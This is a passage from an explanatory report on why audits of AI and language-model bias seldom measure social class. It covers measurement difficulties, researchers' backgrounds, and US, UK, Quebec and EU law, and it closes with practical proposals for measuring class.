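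The burden of measuring class is a good explanation for the lack of data on real speakers and users, but it doesn't explain why so many counterfactual audits leave class out. An auditor who invents a job applicant doesn't have to ask anyone about their income. Adding "low-income" to a medical vignette takes no more work than adding a race. Omar and colleagues, for example, included income labels in their list of patient backgrounds.

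### Categories that change from country to country

Class has no internationally agreed categories, and its signals can mean different things in different countries. A "public school" is free in the United States, but in England the term usually means an old and expensive private school. Even with a standard scale, researchers must make decisions, such as whether rung 4 of the MacArthur ladder counts as lower or middle class.

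Some countries do have official class categories. Britain's statistics office publishes a classification that sorts people into eight classes by occupation. It leaves out wealth and culture, but researchers could use it to compare their results.

Racial categories also vary between countries, and researchers have adapted to this. Tan and colleagues used one set of ethnic groups for Singapore, and Chen and Xiao used another for Australia. National differences make it harder to study class in many countries at once, but they don't prevent a study in a single country.

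### The convenience of a name

A first name alone can signal race or gender, and a program can swap thousands of names into otherwise identical CVs. Class is usually harder to signal. Rivera and Tilcsik used a surname, sports, musical tastes and a mentoring activity, and these signals still had confounds.

Class seems to be measured less often because it is less convenient to include in tests, more than because it is difficult to measure. CV studies usually change the applicant's name and rarely vary class, but medical audits include income much more often because a short label can describe the patient. This evidence is circumstantial, since researchers could have put class labels in CV tests too. They may have avoided them because real applicants rarely describe themselves as working class.

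### Overlap with race and merit

A researcher who finds a class gap has to show that race or ability doesn't explain it. Showing this with real people takes large samples. Dividing 1,000 respondents into three classes, two genders and five ethnic groups makes 30 combinations, with an average of 33 people in each. The rarest combinations might have two or three people.

Some markers of class, such as the university a person attended, can also be read as evidence of merit. Many readers will defend a model that prefers the CV with the better university, but few will defend one that chooses between otherwise identical CVs by the name at the top. Researchers who audit for class bias therefore have to argue for what the right answer would have been, which makes their results easier to dispute. That could put researchers off, though nobody has shown that it does.

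Occupation shows how class can be overlooked when it overlaps with gender. Cercas Curry and colleagues searched for "occupation" and found papers about gender bias. A typical test of this kind checks whether a model assumes that a nurse is a woman and a surgeon is a man. Nurses and surgeons also differ greatly in pay and prestige, so the same jobs could be used to test for class bias.

### Who does the research

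Another proposed reason is that few researchers grew up poor. The evidence on their backgrounds is fairly strong, at least for American universities. *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* (Morgan et al., 2022) surveyed 7,204 tenure-track academics in eight disciplines, including computer science, and estimated that they were up to 25 times as likely as the general population to have a parent with a PhD. Researchers at AI companies may have different backgrounds, but most of them attended the same universities.

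It is less clear that these backgrounds cause the neglect of class. People often study problems they have faced, and a researcher whose parents were professors may never have worried about sounding uneducated. But women and Black people are also underrepresented in computer science, and bias against them has received far more attention. Researchers from those groups did much of the early work on that bias, which suggests that a few people can change what a field studies. Class background is also easier to hide than race or gender, and an academic from a poor family may prefer to hide it.

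The claim is weaker for annotators, the people who label data and rate models' answers. Companies hire many of them in low-wage countries such as Kenya. But pay that is low by American standards doesn't show that a worker is poor by local standards, and some of these annotators are graduates.

Cercas Curry and colleagues report that most NLP data comes from city dwellers, university students, or middle- and upper-class sources such as news outlets. They suggest that researchers in universities and affluent areas may find it harder to recruit poorer people. They also cite a project in India that collected good-quality speech recordings from low-income workers and gave them extra income. Researchers can therefore recruit poorer people when they plan for it.

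Discomfort with discussing class may also play a part. Britain's equalities minister, Bridget Phillipson, said the country had been "squeamish about class for too long" when she announced a government unit on class. That is a politician's opinion, but Cercas Curry and colleagues similarly note that people in many countries consider it impolite to discuss salaries.

### What the law requires

Law gives companies a reason to measure some kinds of bias and ignore others. The table shows how seven laws treat class.

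| Law | Treatment of class | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act | Not covered | Employers |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Covers income from public assistance | Lenders |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Not among the groups auditors must compare | Employers and agencies using automated hiring tools |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Not a protected characteristic, but there is a duty to consider socio-economic disadvantage | For the duty, public bodies in Scotland and Wales |
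| Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms | Covers "social condition" | Employers, landlords, other businesses and public bodies |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Covers "social origin" and "property" | States |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Covers "social origin" and "property" | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law |

#### American employment law

Title VII forbids employers from refusing someone a job because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (govinfo, *§ 2000e–2. Unlawful employment practices*). Other federal laws add age and disability. An employer who rejects a man because he grew up in a trailer park therefore breaks no federal discrimination law, unless the practice also harms one of the protected groups.

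New York City's Local Law 144 applies this approach to software. Before using an automated tool to screen applicants, an employer must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year, and must publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

The groups are sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these, so a company can comply with the law without knowing whether its tool rejects people from poor families.

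The city took these groups from a federal form. Greene (2026) explained in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the number of workers of each sex, race and ethnicity every year since 1966. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which collects the form, proposed ending this requirement, arguing that the data was unnecessary for enforcing the law and a burden on employers. The commission voted 2–1 to end it in December, according to Hsu (2026) in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*.

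The form divided workers into ten broad job categories but did not record their family background, so ending it loses no direct evidence on class origins. But Local Law 144 takes its groups from this requirement, which the federal government is abolishing. If the city has to write its own list, it could add a measure of class.

#### Public assistance in American credit law

Credit law comes closer to protecting poor people. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants because some or all of their income comes from public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that supervises consumer lending, publishes the detailed rules in *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*.

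A lender may still ask how long an applicant's benefits are likely to last, or whether it could seize them if the borrower defaulted. But it must judge the reliability of that income from the applicant's own circumstances, not from group statistics. It also can't discount income just because it comes from part-time work. Suppose two applicants each receive $2,000 a month, one from wages and the other from a disability benefit with no end date. A language model that marked down the second applicant because it associates benefits with missed payments would be making the kind of group judgement the rule forbids.

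These protections cover one sign of poverty, receiving benefits. A supermarket cashier who receives none can't use them to challenge a model that treats her worse because of her job or postcode.

The bureau has also narrowed the ways to prove discrimination. Until 2026, its rules recognised disparate impact, under which a policy neutral on its face can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group and has no good business reason. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this "effects test". A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if a lender designs or uses it as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a protected group. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

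The effects test gave lenders a reason to audit a model's decisions even when nobody intended harm. If a model refused loans in postcodes where people on benefits are concentrated, the pattern of refusals could have supported a claim. Under the new rule, an applicant would need evidence of what the lender intended, and a language model's developer may not know why the model treats a postcode as a sign of risk.

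The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged the new rule in court on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The legal dispute is over how to read the Act, which the bureau says contains no language about effects. Earlier regulators relied on a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

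Disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans, because the Supreme Court has recognised them under that law. But the Act covers characteristics such as race, sex and disability, and doesn't cover income from benefits.

#### Britain's socio-economic duty

The UK Equality Act 2010 has nine protected characteristics, including age, race and sex, but not class. Section 1 separately requires public authorities making strategic decisions to consider how to reduce the unequal outcomes that result from socio-economic disadvantage (Isaac and Lopez, 2023, *The socio-economic duty in action*).

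Parliament passed the Act in 2010, but successive governments did not bring this duty into force in England. Scotland brought it into force in April 2018, and Wales followed on 31 March 2021 under *The Equality Act 2010 (Commencement No. 15) (Wales) Order 2021* (2021). The Act does not apply in Northern Ireland (Humanists UK, *Socio-economic discrimination*).

England may follow. In April 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government would bring the duty into force and was drafting guidance, but gave no date, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), a record of parliamentary answers. In September the government announced its first Class Unit, which will join existing units on race, women, LGBT+ people and disability. Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Time to end class squeamishness* (2026) lists the duty among the unit's early priorities. The duty was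 still not in force in England in November, when Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Better access to public services central to new Class Unit agenda* (2026) described bringing it into force as part of the unit's work.

The duty could lead public bodies to test AI for class bias. A health board choosing a triage chatbot for a whole region would arguably be making a strategic decision, and could ask the supplier for results broken down by income. But the duty doesn't bind private employers or banks, and it gives people who are rejected no right to sue for damages.

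An earlier government refused to commence the duty because it requires no specific action and could become a "tick-box exercise", according to another answer recorded by Parallel Parliament. It also objected that the duty aims to equalise outcomes rather than opportunities. The first objection has some force for AI, since an authority could consider class, record that it had done so, and buy an untested model anyway. Guidance on what evidence to collect would make this harder.

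#### Quebec and Europe

Quebec's charter goes further by forbidding discrimination based on "social condition". Courts there interpret this as a person's place in society, as shown by income, occupation and education, the usual components of SES. Many of the cases involve landlords who refused tenants on welfare. A job applicant in Montreal who could show that a screening model marked her down for receiving welfare would have a legal argument that an applicant in New York lacks under federal law.

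The European Convention on Human Rights covers both "social origin" and "property", but its ban on discrimination applies only in connection with another right in the Convention. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has no such condition, but it applies mainly to public authorities. The EU's more detailed laws on discrimination at work cover sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not class.

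This leaves the EU AI Act unclear about class. The Act treats systems for recruitment, university admissions, credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage as high-risk. It requires their developers to examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Because the Act does not list the groups to compare, one developer could reasonably conclude that the Charter's mention of social origin brings class within this requirement, while another could test only the characteristics in the employment laws.

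The AI Act mentions economic circumstances more directly in its list of banned practices, which includes AI that exploits someone's vulnerability due to a "specific social or economic situation" in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm. This rule might cover an assistant that pressed desperate people into ruinous loans, but probably not one that gave poorer applicants lower scores.

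European privacy law is less of an obstacle to measuring class than to measuring race, because it places stricter conditions on data about race and ethnicity than on data about income, education or occupation. An employer in the EU may therefore find it legally easier to record a parent's job than an applicant's race.

#### How much the law explains

The law is a large part of why commercial audits rarely measure class. A company that pays for an audit under Local Law 144 will usually get only the comparisons the law requires, and class isn't one of them. Companies also face lawsuits that include claims about race and age, such as the one against Workday, but an American applicant would struggle to bring a similar one over class.

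The law doesn't fully explain why academics measure class less often, because no law requires university researchers to study particular biases. Legal protection also doesn't guarantee attention. Age and disability are protected in both the United States and Britain, but *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* lists both among the characteristics that only a small fraction of papers on stereotypes mention. The law may still influence academics indirectly, through official categories, available data and funding.

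### Whether race and gender audits already catch class bias

One defence of measuring class less often is that class overlaps with race and gender, so a tool biased against poor people will also fail a test for racial bias. For example, in the 1960s the Duke Power Company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. About 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that such a requirement was illegal unless it was related to the job. A law about race had thus removed an educational barrier for white workers without diplomas too.

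This works only when the overlap is large. Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of applicants from better-off families and 20% of those from poorer ones, and ignores race completely. If 30% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants come from poorer families, the selection rates are:

White applicants: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%

Black applicants: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

The impact ratio for race is 30 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.88, which is above the usual warning level of 0.8, so the tool looks acceptable in an audit by race. But the ratio for class is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, which means the tool halves a poor applicant's chances. An audit by gender would show almost no difference, because men and women come from poor families about equally often.

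The overlap helps even less in a counterfactual audit that changes only the name. Both versions of each CV have the same school, job and address, so any penalty for those signals affects both equally and does not show up in the comparison. The test can detect class bias only through what the names suggest about class.

Existing results also show that race, gender and class biases can differ in direction. In Chupilkin's loan test, an auditor who checked only race and gender would have concluded that the models slightly favoured disadvantaged groups, and would have missed the education penalty, which was larger than the race or gender effect.

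The overlap between race and class is a better reason to add class to race audits than to leave it out. Names signal both, so a racial gap may partly reflect the model's response to class. An auditor could find out how much by stating or varying the applicant's class background.

### Practical ways to measure class

For studies of real people, Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend objective measures such as education, income and occupation, or at least the MacArthur ladder if those are impractical. When researchers can't question the people who wrote a text, they should describe what is known about the population it came from. Bender and Friedman had already proposed in 2018 that every language dataset should state the SES of its speakers and annotators. They did not suggest a standard way to measure it, which may be one reason so few datasets comply.

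A question about childhood would help separate people's class origins from their current position. Britain's Social Mobility Commission recommends asking what job the main earner in the household did when the respondent was about 14. A barrister whose mother cleaned offices would count as working class by origin but might choose rung 9 on the ladder. Researchers need both answers to tell whether a model responds to her background or to her current position. The government plans to close the commission, so the new Class Unit would be a natural place to maintain the question.

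Auditors who use fictional applicants need tested signals of class more than they need questionnaires. Before using a hobby or school in a CV, they could show it to a few hundred people from the relevant country and ask them to guess the applicant's family income, race, gender and ability. If polo and pick-up soccer led to very different guesses about race as well as income, the pair would be a poor test of class. Pairs that differed mainly in perceived income could go into a shared collection, so that research teams wouldn't each have to invent their own. Researchers would need to update the collection regularly and make separate versions for different countries.

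The easiest improvement would be for AI companies to publish their BBQ scores for each characteristic instead of only the overall result, since they already have their models' answers to the questions about socioeconomic status. These scores would show how a model handles obvious stereotypes, but not how it treats a user whose class it infers from an email.

Employers could invite applicants to answer the question about a parent's occupation after they apply, and keep the answers from recruiters and the model. An auditor could then calculate the impact ratio by class in the same way as by race, and also compare classes within each racial group. Some applicants would decline to answer, and those who answered might not be typical. A careless or dishonest employer could also use the answers to discriminate, though storing them separately and publishing only group totals would reduce that risk.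 In the hiring example above, an auditor with answers to this one question would have found that the tool was selecting poorer applicants at half the rate of richer ones.
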